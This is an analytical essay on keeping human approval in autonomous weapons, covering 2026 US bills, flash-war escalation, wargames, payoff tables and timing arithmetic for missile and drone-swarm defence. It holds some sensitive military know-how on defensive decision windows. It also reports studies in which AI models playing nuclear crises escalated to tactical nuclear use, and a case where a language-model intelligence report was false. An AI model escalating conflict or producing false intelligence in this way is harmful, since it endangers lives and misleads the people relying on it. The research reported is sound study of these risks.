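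If the ship's commander sends their own drones to destroy the trucks that launched the raid, the conditions favour human approval. The trucks may be on a road among civilian ones, and the drones may need an hour to reach them. A person can look at a picture of each truck before the drone attacks, and skipping that check would save only a few seconds. If jamming could cut the link, the commander must either call off the attack beforehand or let the drones choose their own targets. That decision would be hard even if a person could approve each target instantly.

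An enemy that defended its own ship without the officer's one decision would gain a minute out of nearly seven. It would gain even less against an officer who had authorised the fire before the drones appeared.

NSCAI called it "neither realistic nor desirable" to require a person to authorise every step of a lethal engagement. It warned that commanders might respond to such a rule by using unguided weapons, which could do more harm to civilians. That is plausible, since an unguided bomb has no automatic steps to approve once it is falling. But a less strict rule, requiring only that a person choose each target, would not push commanders towards unguided bombs in the same way, because they already use many homing missiles under that condition.

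### What the proposed rules would cost in time

If setting human control according to the task is a good idea, rules based on it should not slow US forces much in the fights where speed matters most. Three sets of proposals from 2026 allow a rough check of this.

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (H.R. 9729), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make any use of force with an autonomous or AI-enabled system subject to "human command responsibility". The Pentagon would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each such use of force. Any decision to use such a system to kill intentionally would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". For the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify any target using a source that did not come exclusively from AI.

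The Pentagon can identify the responsible people beforehand, so this need not take any time in battle. The wording on oversight should also cause little delay. Oversight is enough by itself, so a weapon that fires automatically while a person watches would seem to comply. The wording also refers to a decision to use the system, which a commander might make once for a whole mission.

The target check is more likely to cause delay. For a strike on a headquarters, a commander can compare the AI's finding with a scout's report long before anyone launches a missile. But drones that search for tanks find their targets during flight. Somebody might then have to check each tank, because the bill doesn't specify whether the Pentagon may count a whole formation as one target.

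None of these duties would apply to US missile defences or to other systems designed to stop weapons used against the United States or its forces. Defences in both of Emil Michael's scenarios, a hypersonic missile and a night-time drone raid on a base, would appear to be exempt. The exemption is wider than is needed to solve the speed problem, because it also removes the duty to identify a responsible commander. It may also be too narrow in some cases. For example, a gun that shoots at unarmed scout drones might not qualify, because a scout isn't obviously a weapon.

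The bill would also require the Pentagon to report within a year on how far these rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. Congress would then have evidence of how much the rules slow forces down, which both sides of this dispute now mostly have to guess.

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill on 16 July with Republican Tom Barrett of Michigan and two other Democrats, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The House sent it to the Armed Services Committee, and it does not appear to have advanced since. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) noted that the bill would put human oversight, now only a matter of Pentagon policy, into federal law.

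The defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 is a more likely route into law, since Congress has passed such a bill every year for decades. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version on 10 June by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Arms Control Today reported that the Senate version would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, step in and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets. None of this requires a person to approve each shot, and the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version is less detailed and mostly requires the Pentagon to update its own directive.

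The Senate text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill exempts weapons that fire at equipment to stop time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as an operator supervises the weapons. It could also exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defense secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, but any of the congressional defense committees could block the exemption within 30 days.

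The Coons–Reed bill would add months to a weapon's approval more than it would add seconds to decisions in combat. It would require a review before prototyping, which the current senior review doesn't cover, and each approval would expire after three years. However, one under secretary would lead the reviews, whereas several senior officials must now approve a weapon. The extra reviews are the sort of delay that Hegseth complains about. They wouldn't slow down a crew under attack, but the crew might have to fight without a weapon that was still waiting for approval.

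The House passed its version of the authorisation bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). A Senate attempt to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, was still asking Congress to add protections, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. As of early December, the two chambers did not appear to have agreed on a final text.

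In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made the most specific proposal. It wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. Time-critical defences would be exempt.

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that they gain little from waiting longer than about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on telling friend from foe in combat. Watching a road is a different task from deciding whether a lorry carries missiles, so five seconds is only a rough figure. ARI describes it as a minimum that doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight.

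ARI says an operator can't take in a machine's recommendation and override it when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. An operator who gets five seconds might therefore approve whatever the machine suggests, which is what the rule is meant to prevent. ARI replies that time is only the first condition, and that operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

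The warship's guns would be exempt from the five-second rule, and five seconds per truck would hardly matter in an hour-long hunt. Five seconds could matter a great deal in air combat, where a missile travelling one kilometre per second covers five kilometres in that time. Kendall's argument from speed is strongest against these proposals there. If jamming has cut the link to a weapon, nobody can use the five seconds, so the rule would forbid the attack unless the commander had waived it beforehand. ARI calls lost communications the strongest operational case for removing the human, but also the case where a mistake is most dangerous, because nobody can stop the weapon.

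### How far a flexible standard can stretch

A standard that changes with the task might permit anything. In May 2026 Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". Eric Wesley, a retired Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, agreed in Small Wars Journal, but asked when the human has to decide. They imagined a commander who lets an autonomous weapon attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour within a marked area, under set rules for firing and breaking off.

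That commander has clearly made a decision. But suppose the commander authorises extending the hour to a week, the area to a province, and the target to any military vehicle. Nobody can then predict what the weapon will attack, yet the commander could still claim to have exercised human judgment. In 2021, NSCAI foresaw some of the pressure to loosen control in this way, warning that competition could lead states to favour weapons that react faster and leave people less time to oversee them.

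The wording of the bills does little to prevent this. The Senate draft would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), so the strength of the ban depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The Coons–Reed bill defines its levels by risk. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 is for weapons that pose a moderate to high risk. The bill doesn't specify what a person must do differently at each level.

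The Senate draft, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced, also requires "ultimate human responsibility". A commander could have ultimate responsibility for an attack by answering for it afterwards, despite having decided little about it beforehand. The House sponsors of H.R. 9729 promised "meaningful human oversight" in a press release, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but the word "meaningful" isn't in the bill.

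An amendment that Barrett offered to the authorisation bill in June has a different weakness, because the Pentagon could change much of what the law required by rewriting its own directive. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) ties the human-judgment requirement to Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation", and President Trump has already ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive.

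Wesley and Poynton reply that a strict rule can become meaningless too. They describe an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm a target that the machine has already identified. The operator clicks "approve" and satisfies the rule, but hasn't had time to judge anything. They would instead have commanders set limits on the target, area and time, keep the ability to stop the weapon, and remain legally accountable for it. Requirements for human review would be strictest in populated areas and whenever the target is a person. They would ban autonomous nuclear launches and any system whose actions people cannot predict, audit or reconstruct.

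This answers the objection only if the limits are specific enough for someone else to check. An inspector can check whether a weapon stayed in one valley for one hour, but not whether a commander's judgment was "appropriate". Wesley and Poynton don't specify a maximum area or duration.

One practical test would be to ask commanders beforehand what a weapon will attack, then compare their answers with the weapon's records. A commander who is often wrong has authorised the weapon to do too much. The Senate draft would help by requiring weapons to record how they selected targets and the Pentagon to track failures and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

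## The case that matching machine speed makes war harder to control

Kendall and the officials who would vary human control with the task are arguing about how to fight well. Other critics, many of them academics and former Pentagon officials, think a side could win nearly every exchange of fire by going faster and still end up in a bigger war than it wanted. They think premise 3, that the faster side wins, may hold for individual engagements but not for whole wars.

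In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), Stephen Herzog, a professor at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, describes a scenario in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. An AI system that manages the battle reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The submarine is an excellent choice for destroying the target, but Chinese leaders might now have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether they are under nuclear attack. The AI system has not malfunctioned, and a human officer who thought only about the target could make the same choice. Human approval therefore helps here only if the person approving the strike has the time and the responsibility to consider how Chinese leaders will interpret it.

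### Flash war

Paul Scharre calls the danger a flash war. Scharre is vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and led the Pentagon team that wrote the first version of Directive 3000.09. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he asked whether automated forces might "escalate in ways that humans really struggle to control".

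Suppose two navies are patrolling the same strait during a crisis, each with armed drones that may return fire by themselves. It could go like this:

1. A faulty sensor makes one of Blue's drones swerve towards a Red drone.
2. Red's software takes the swerve for an attack and shoots the drone down.
3. Blue's other drones register a hostile shot and fire on every Red drone in range.
4. Red's shore batteries, programmed to protect the drones, launch missiles at the ship that controls Blue's.
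5. Two minutes after the swerve, the missiles hit the ship. Officers on both sides have had time to see that something is wrong, but not to find out what or to reach each other.

Only the sensor malfunctioned. Every later shot followed a rule that somebody had approved, and each rule is sensible by itself, since a drone that waits for permission to return fire may not survive. The trouble comes from how the two navies' rules combine, which neither could have tested because each keeps its software secret from the other. An officer who authorises fire at incoming drones in a wedge of sky has to foresee what will fly into it, and in the strait, each side's officers would also have to foresee how the other side's software would act.

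The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made a similar case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They imagined two swarms close to each other in a crisis. Each side would want its swarm to react at once, because waiting could mean losing it. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket's flame might then start the shooting. They also expected an arms race, as each side tried to react faster than the other. And if swarms could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, the enemy would have a reason to keep those forces ready to launch at shorter notice. Altmann and Sauer concluded that states should restrict autonomous weapons by treaty.

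People misread signals too. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Slower weapons would have given the two teams more time to discover the misunderstanding, though they would not have prevented it.

### What stopped the 2010 crash

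Scharre's comparison is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 percent of its value within minutes and recovered in less than an hour, as Keating recounts. US market regulators later traced much of the crash to one automated sale. A fund company had set a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' algorithms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, with each program again following its instructions.

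The futures price stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Five seconds was enough because the pause applied to everybody. Exchanges also cancelled some of the most extreme trades afterwards. Two navies in a strait have no authority over them that can stop both at once, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Scharre said there was no good way to call a "timeout" in war.

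A more reassuring difference is that trades happen in milliseconds, while drones and missiles have to fly to their targets and eventually run out, so a flash war at sea would take minutes or hours. Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous use of AI to be in cyberwarfare, where distance and supplies matter much less. He also thinks that fighting too fast for people to follow across a whole front is probably decades away.

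The nearest military equivalent to a trading pause is a pause that each side builds into its own systems. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, reports that arms control experts proposed to NSCAI automated "tripwires" that would block escalatory moves until a person approved them. Blue would lose its drones if a tripwire stopped them from defending themselves. It would lose much less if the tripwire let them keep shooting at Red's drones but required approval before anything fired at a crewed ship or at the coast. If both sides had used this second kind of tripwire, the fight in the strait might have ended at step 3.

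In CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz suggested another remedy, an agreement on autonomous systems like the one the American and Soviet navies signed in 1972 on incidents at sea. The 1972 agreement governed how the two navies' ships and aircraft behaved near each other. It was easier to accept because it didn't limit what either navy could build.

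### The commission's warning

NSCAI, which called defending without AI an invitation to disaster, also expected AI to speed up warfare generally, "reducing the time and space available for de-escalatory measures". It warned that unintended escalation could start if a system failed, if people or machines misread a signal, or if two sides' systems interacted in ways nobody had tested, as in Scharre's flash war.

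The commissioners still wanted the United States to build the weapons, test them thoroughly and discuss the risks with Russia and China. But a country can test only its own weapons, and the commission doubted that rivals were as careful with theirs. On the CNAS panel, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that militaries would feel pressure to keep up with any adversary that might be faster, which worried her more because current systems weren't robust. That pressure could lead a government to use a weapon before finishing the tests the commission relied on.

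### What wargames have found

RAND, a US research organisation, built a wargame around this problem for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), whose lead author was Yuna Wong. In the scenario, China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. Instead, she said, the fighting escalated until people died, and "it was a different game after that". The machines escalated in ways the players hadn't expected and couldn't manage, which *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* attributes partly to speed.

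Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. This is risky because a more autonomous setting leaves less chance to stop a mistake just when both sides are most nervous. The other side may not even notice the change, since, as Kendall points out, outsiders cannot easily see whether a person or the software fires the weapon. RAND's team also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

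This was one game, and someone had to decide how weapons that didn't exist would behave. It can show how an escalation might unfold but not how likely one is. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would need to play the same crisis many times, with and without human approval.

In a more recent wargame, held at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, Keating and a group of political staffers and China specialists played China's top military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan. A naval commander asked to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. It had been right 95 percent of the time in tests but had never been used in combat. The group turned it on and kept a human in the loop, but the system malfunctioned and killed Americans on a US ship, and the crisis worsened.

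The organisers had written that malfunction into the script, so it isn't evidence about real systems. The players' decisions are better evidence. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. If governments would do the same, premise 2 is weaker than it looks, though these players were in a Washington conference room and had no real ships at risk.

Several researchers have used AI models as the players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had leading models play out nuclear crises. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that those models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the simulations. League and Dawson ran their own game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and the models found ways to avoid war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models started using nuclear weapons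 only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models describe their own moves, whereas Payne offered a menu, and they don't know which difference mattered. If the goal does matter that much, a system told only to win would be more dangerous than one told to win without widening the war. But these models took turns with no time limit, so the results are weak evidence about speed. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) comes a bit closer by having models react to one another's moves. Even models that recognised the risk of escalation could get drawn into an escalating exchange, although Mazarr calls the evidence anecdotal.

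### Petrov's decision

The best-known case in which a person's hesitation helped is from the Cold War. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, according to the World Economic Forum (2018), a siren sounded in the bunker where Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was watching for American missiles, and the system reported five of them. Protocol required Petrov to report an attack to his superiors. But he had what he called a "funny feeling", and he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he treated it as a false alarm. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches, much like the glint that Altmann and Sauer imagined.

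Petrov had a few minutes to think, and he used them to consider how a real attack would look, which the warning system didn't take into account. With ten seconds, he might have had nothing to go on but the protocol. A programmer could have made the computer discount warnings of small attacks, but only by thinking of it beforehand. Scharre points out that nobody has data on surprise nuclear attacks with which to train an AI or check its answers. The Soviets did try to predict one by computer, using a system called VRYAN that tracked signs such as American stocks of blood. The KGB judged its agents on how much information they sent in, so they sent in bogus reports.

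People tell this story because the alarm was false. If it had been real, Petrov's decision would have left the Soviet leadership even less time to respond. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, although Rodriguez thinks they would almost certainly have retaliated. A mistaken nuclear launch is also far worse than a ship's gun firing at a seagull. Petrov's case supports slowing down decisions that could widen a war, but it has little bearing on the last seconds of a missile's flight. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must stay in control of nuclear launches, as Scharre and Depp (2026) note in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*.

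In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The military planned to intercept the ship but didn't board it. An analyst had used a language model to produce the report, and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, points out that this happened under direct human supervision. Human supervision therefore didn't prevent the error, but an interception at sea takes time to prepare, and an automatic response would have left less time for anyone to find the mistake.

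### Two payoff tables

Whether a government should remove human approval depends partly on what its rival will do. In this payoff table, two rivals, Blue and Red, each choose whether to keep or remove it. Each outcome has illustrative scores from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), with Blue's score first.

| | Red keeps the human | Red removes the human |
|---|---|---|
| Blue keeps the human | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Blue removes the human | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

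If Red keeps its human in the loop, Blue scores 3 by removing its own and 2 by keeping it. If Red removes its human, Blue scores 1 by removing its own and 0 by keeping it. Blue should therefore remove its human whatever it believes about Red, and Red should do the same. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they end up with 1 each although both would prefer 2. Kendall's 2023 claim fits this table, since he did not make it conditional on what the enemy does.

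Now suppose that the risk of an accidental war outweighs the advantage of being faster than a rival that has kept the human. The 2s and 3s change places:

| | Red keeps the human | Red removes the human |
|---|---|---|
| Blue keeps the human | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Blue removes the human | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Blue now does best by copying Red, so it has to estimate the chance, *p*, that Red will remove the human. Keeping the human earns Blue an average of 3(1 − *p*). Removing the human earns 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is 2 − *p*. Removing is better only if *p* is more than one half.

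Both sides can end up with automated forces here even though neither wants that. If Blue thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Red will remove the human, keeping its own human in the loop is worth 1.2 to Blue and removing the human is worth 1.4, so Blue removes the human. Red makes the same calculation about Blue. Each side then gets 1, when both could have had 3 by keeping the human, and each takes the other's decision as proof that it was right to worry. American officials who say in public that a force with a human in the loop will lose are giving Red a reason to raise its estimate that Blue will remove the human.

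The argument therefore holds only if the first table applies or there is good evidence about the rival. NSCAI confused the two situations when it discussed nuclear launches. It argued that countries would have less incentive to build risky automatic command systems if they were confident that others weren't building them, and called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma". But in a prisoner's dilemma that confidence doesn't help, because Blue does better by removing the human even if it is sure Red won't. The commission's reasoning fits the second table, in which reassurance can work.

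Different weapons probably belong in different tables. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles helps its owner whatever the rival does and barely threatens the rival, so it doesn't produce a dilemma. Armed drones that patrol next to the rival's drones seem to fit the second table better.

### Replies

People who want to match machine speed can answer that losing is also a danger. The second table gives defeat by a faster rival a score of 0, only one point worse than a war between two automated forces. A government that expected to lose Taiwan or its fleet might score defeat at −3. Keeping the human would then be worth 3 − 6*p*, and Blue should remove the human if it thought the chance that Red would do so was more than one in five. Robert Work raised this worry when he asked how the United States would respond if competitors went "to Terminators" that made bad decisions faster.

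The reply is sound but limited, because the critics can change a score too. If a war between automated forces could go nuclear, that outcome might also deserve −3, and Blue would then gain nothing by removing the human when Red has done so. Winning quickly has its own risk. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that if better AI let the United States rapidly win a war over Taiwan, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

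The tables also leave out the option of keeping human approval with a tested automatic mode in reserve. If this reserve raised Blue's score for facing a faster Red from 0 to 0.8, and the other scores in the second table stayed the same, keeping human approval would be the better choice until *p* reached about 83 percent. Red might see the automatic mode as a threat, though.

Another reply is that restraint by one side doesn't stop the other. NSCAI expected Russian and Chinese promises under a treaty to be "empty". But some precautions are worth taking even if the other side doesn't. According to Breaking Defense (2024), CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran an exercise about a crisis in the South China Sea, in which a US carrier group supported the Philippines and both sides had large uncrewed forces. The experts who took part concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its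 drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. Breaking Defense explained that the rules would reduce the risk of accidents and of escalation by algorithm. The exercise answers only part of the objection, because a side that alone limits how close its drones may pass risks little, but one that alone holds its fire could lose a ship.

Proponents have a stronger argument when they say that reliable defences can reduce the pressure to strike first. Because a ship's automatic guns react at machine speed, a captain who trusts them to stop the first few missiles has more time to find out whether the launch was a mistake. But a defence good enough to stop most of a rival's retaliation could increase the pressure, because its owner might be tempted to attack and the rival would know it. Scharre adds that AI could make surprise attacks harder by helping each side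 see what the other is doing. In Ukraine, drones already spot troops gathering for an assault.

Automation might also prevent a war by making a threat more believable. Horowitz imagined the 1962 Cuban missile crisis with autonomous American ships that would fire at any Soviet ship crossing the blockade line. If Moscow believed they would fire, it would know that President Kennedy couldn't back down at the last moment. But the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* notes that the Soviets might have thought he was bluffing. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) extend the idea to nuclear threats, which they think AI could make more effective.

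A threat of this kind works because no one can stop the ships from firing, so they would also fire on a freighter that crossed the line because its captain never got the message. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers a blockade China's most likely strategy against Taiwan, and thinks senior US policymakers would probably limit the use of autonomous weapons in responding to one because of the risk of escalation.

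## How much time a human has against missiles and swarms

Simple arithmetic can show which attacks fit the argument's first premise, that some will leave less time than a human decision needs.

Accounts from US Navy crews in the Red Sea give a rough idea of how long a decision takes. The captain of the destroyer USS Mason had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do about each ballistic missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni militia, according to Rev's transcript of a February 2024 CBS broadcast, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Nieberg (2024) reported in *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* that the captain of another destroyer, the USS Carney, put the whole process at "nine to 20 seconds". In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was coming towards them and whether they could hit it, and make sure nobody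 was on deck. Crews may be able to decide faster than this, because these figures are the time they had available.

### From detection to impact

A ship that wants to stop a missile has to get through these steps in order:

1. A sensor detects the missile.
2. A computer combines several detections into a track, which gives the missile's course and speed.
3. The crew or the computer identifies the missile as hostile.
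4. A person decides whether to fire, if there is a human in the loop.
5. The ship launches an interceptor.
6. The interceptor flies out and meets the missile.

The person gets whatever time the other steps leave:

decision time = (*D* − *d*)/*v* − *d*/*u* − *m*

Here *D* is the distance at which the ship detects the missile, *d* is the closest distance at which the ship can safely destroy it, *v* is the missile's speed and *u* is the interceptor's speed. *m* is the time that tracking, identification and launch take without the person.

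In a textbook example from *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman imagine a ship that detects a missile 56 km away, flying at the speed of sound. The ship launches an equally fast interceptor ten seconds later, and the two meet 26 km from the ship. If a person delayed the launch by another ten seconds, they would meet about 1.7 km closer. Tripling the attacking missile's speed would shorten the distance far more, to 11 km.

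Engineers can also give the person more time by shortening the other steps. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) described radar upgrades that would cut the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one. Ousborne also wanted crews to set up their weapons beforehand with rules suited to the threat, a form of advance authorisation, because he didn't think they should try to react in real time.

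### A sea-skimming missile

The curve of the Earth blocks radar, so a missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden until it is close. The distance at which radar can first detect it, called the radar horizon, is roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km away. The missile will cover that distance in about 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, or 28 seconds at 1,000 metres per second.

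Suppose the ship has to destroy the missile at least 5 km away, its interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second, and tracking, identification and launch take ten seconds. A person then has about 60 seconds to decide when facing the slower missile and about 8 seconds when facing the faster one.

In the US Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, Smith (2010) collected the speeds and flight heights of 19 real anti-ship missiles and calculated when each would cross the horizon of a radar 17 metres up. The last column of this table applies the same interceptor assumptions to four of these missiles.

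| Missile | Speed (Mach) | Height | Radar horizon | Horizon to impact | Left for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silkworm | 0.8 | 100 m | 58 km | 214 s | 181 s |
| Exocet MM38 | 0.9 | 3 m | 24 km | 79 s | 47 s |
| BrahMos | 2.0 | 5 m | 26 km | 39 s | 16 s |
| Sunburn Kh-41 | 3.0 | 3 m | 24 km | 24 s | 4 s |

A crew as quick as those in the Red Sea could approve a shot at a Silkworm or an Exocet with time to spare. It would probably have just enough time against a BrahMos, but not against a Sunburn. If better equipment halved the ten seconds for the other steps, the crew would have about nine seconds against the Sunburn, which might be enough. The crew would have less time against any of these missiles if jamming or rough seas delayed detection. Premise 1 therefore holds for the fastest sea-skimming missiles but not for many others.

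A ship sometimes gets as many shots with a person approving fire as it does without one. Smith assumes that a ship fires, checks whether it has hit, and needs ten seconds before firing again. In the example with the 20-metre radar, a fully automatic ship gets three shots at the slower missile before the missile comes within 5 km. If a person takes 15 seconds to approve fire, the ship still gets three shots, although only just. It gets two if the person takes another 15 seconds before the second shot. Against the faster missile, even the automatic ship has no time for a second shot after a miss, so it would do better to launch two interceptors at once. One approval can cover both.

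Raising the radar can gain much more time than deciding faster. By the same formula, a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the missile from about 235 km away. Even at 1,000 metres per second, the missile would need nearly four minutes to reach the ship. But the ship would need to be able to aim its interceptors using the aircraft's radar, and an enemy might shoot the aircraft down.

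More time doesn't help if the crew misses the warning. In 1987 an Iraqi jet launched an Exocet at the frigate USS Stark from 22.5 nautical miles, about two minutes before impact. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant object on the surface, according to Station HYPO, a naval history website. The crew spent part of the remaining time calling the pilot on the radio. A lookout later reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, and the missile hit seconds afterwards. The crew lost most of its time while trying to detect and identify the threat, before anyone had to decide whether to shoot at it.

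### A hundred drones

A swarm is too large for one-by-one approval if the defender has fewer than *N* × *t*/*T* operators, where *N* is the number of drones, *T* is the seconds before they arrive and *t* is the seconds each approval takes. A hundred drones flying at 50 metres per second and detected 5 km away will arrive in 100 seconds. An operator who takes five seconds per drone can approve 20 shots in that time, so the defender needs five operators.

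The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. All of these drones fly at 50 metres per second:

| Drones | Detected at | Time available | Seconds per approval | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 km | 100 s | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 km | 400 s | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 km | 100 s | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 3 km | 60 s | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 5 km | 100 s | 15 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 5 km | 100 s | 5 | 50 |

These are minimum numbers, because the guns also need time to fire after the last approval. The fourth row is close to General Murray's example and supports his doubt that one person could approve every shot. Five operators might be feasible on a destroyer. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) reports that 10 to 20 sailors are on watch in a destroyer's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights. An infantry platoon could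 hardly spare five people, and nobody will have fifty operators available. The operators would also have to divide the drones between them without missing any.

But the guns may also be too slow. A gun that needs four seconds per drone can destroy at most 25 in 100 seconds, while one operator can approve 20. Letting the gun fire automatically would destroy five more drones, and the other 75 would still get through. With four such guns, automatic fire could in principle stop the whole swarm, while waiting for the single operator's approval would let 80 drones through. Speeding up approval therefore matters most to a defender that already has plenty of weapons. Boord and Hoffman note that launchers can usually fire only one interceptor at a time, with a pause between launches, which is one reason simultaneous attacks work.

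Jamming can avoid this limit because a single decision to jam may affect many drones at once. Defense One reports that the Marine Corps' MADIS air-defence vehicle carries a jammer as well as missiles and a gun. Jamming works less well on drones that can fly without a radio link, and General Gainey thinks Russia is giving its drones more autonomy partly to evade such defences.

Approving fire at a whole group, as the warship's officer did with forty drones, takes no longer for a thousand drones than for a hundred. If the approval takes 15 seconds, it uses less than a sixth of the time available in the original example.

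Group approval also fails if the drones appear close enough. Drones launched from a truck 500 metres outside an air base would arrive in ten seconds, before the operator had finished approving them. Only advance authorisation would let the guns fire in time. A swarm that split up and came from twenty directions at different moments would also be harder to approve. If each small group needed ten seconds, the operator would need 200 seconds to approve all twenty and would have only 100.

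Friendly aircraft are a more common problem. An officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile coming out of Yemen was easy to recognise but that drones "just act like airplanes", and airplanes can be friendly or hostile. A former destroyer captain said crews check doubtful radar contacts one at a time, which is hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. An operator who spent five seconds ruling out each of 15 friendly aircraft would use 75 of the 100 seconds, but could then quickly approve fire at everything else.

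An automatic gun would still have to tell the drones from the aircraft. A computer might do this faster, for example by using the aircraft's identification signals, but it could send the result to an operator as easily as to a gun. The case for removing the person is strongest when nothing friendly is in the air.

The Red Sea attacks were usually much slower than these examples. On 26 December 2023 the destroyer USS Laboon and carrier jets shot down 12 drones and five missiles over ten hours, according to Nieberg. At 15 seconds each, those 17 decisions would have taken just over four minutes. Some of the drones and missiles may have arrived close together, and a richer enemy could send far more at once.

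### A hypersonic weapon

A person has time to approve a shot at some very fast weapons. The Houthis' ballistic missiles flew at about five times the speed of sound, and the Mason's captain could see them when they were one or two minutes away. By February 2024, four US warships had shot down more than a dozen of them. The Congressional Research Service notes that a hypersonic glide vehicle, which a rocket carries up and releases to glide to its target, is no faster than the warhead of a long-range ballistic missile.

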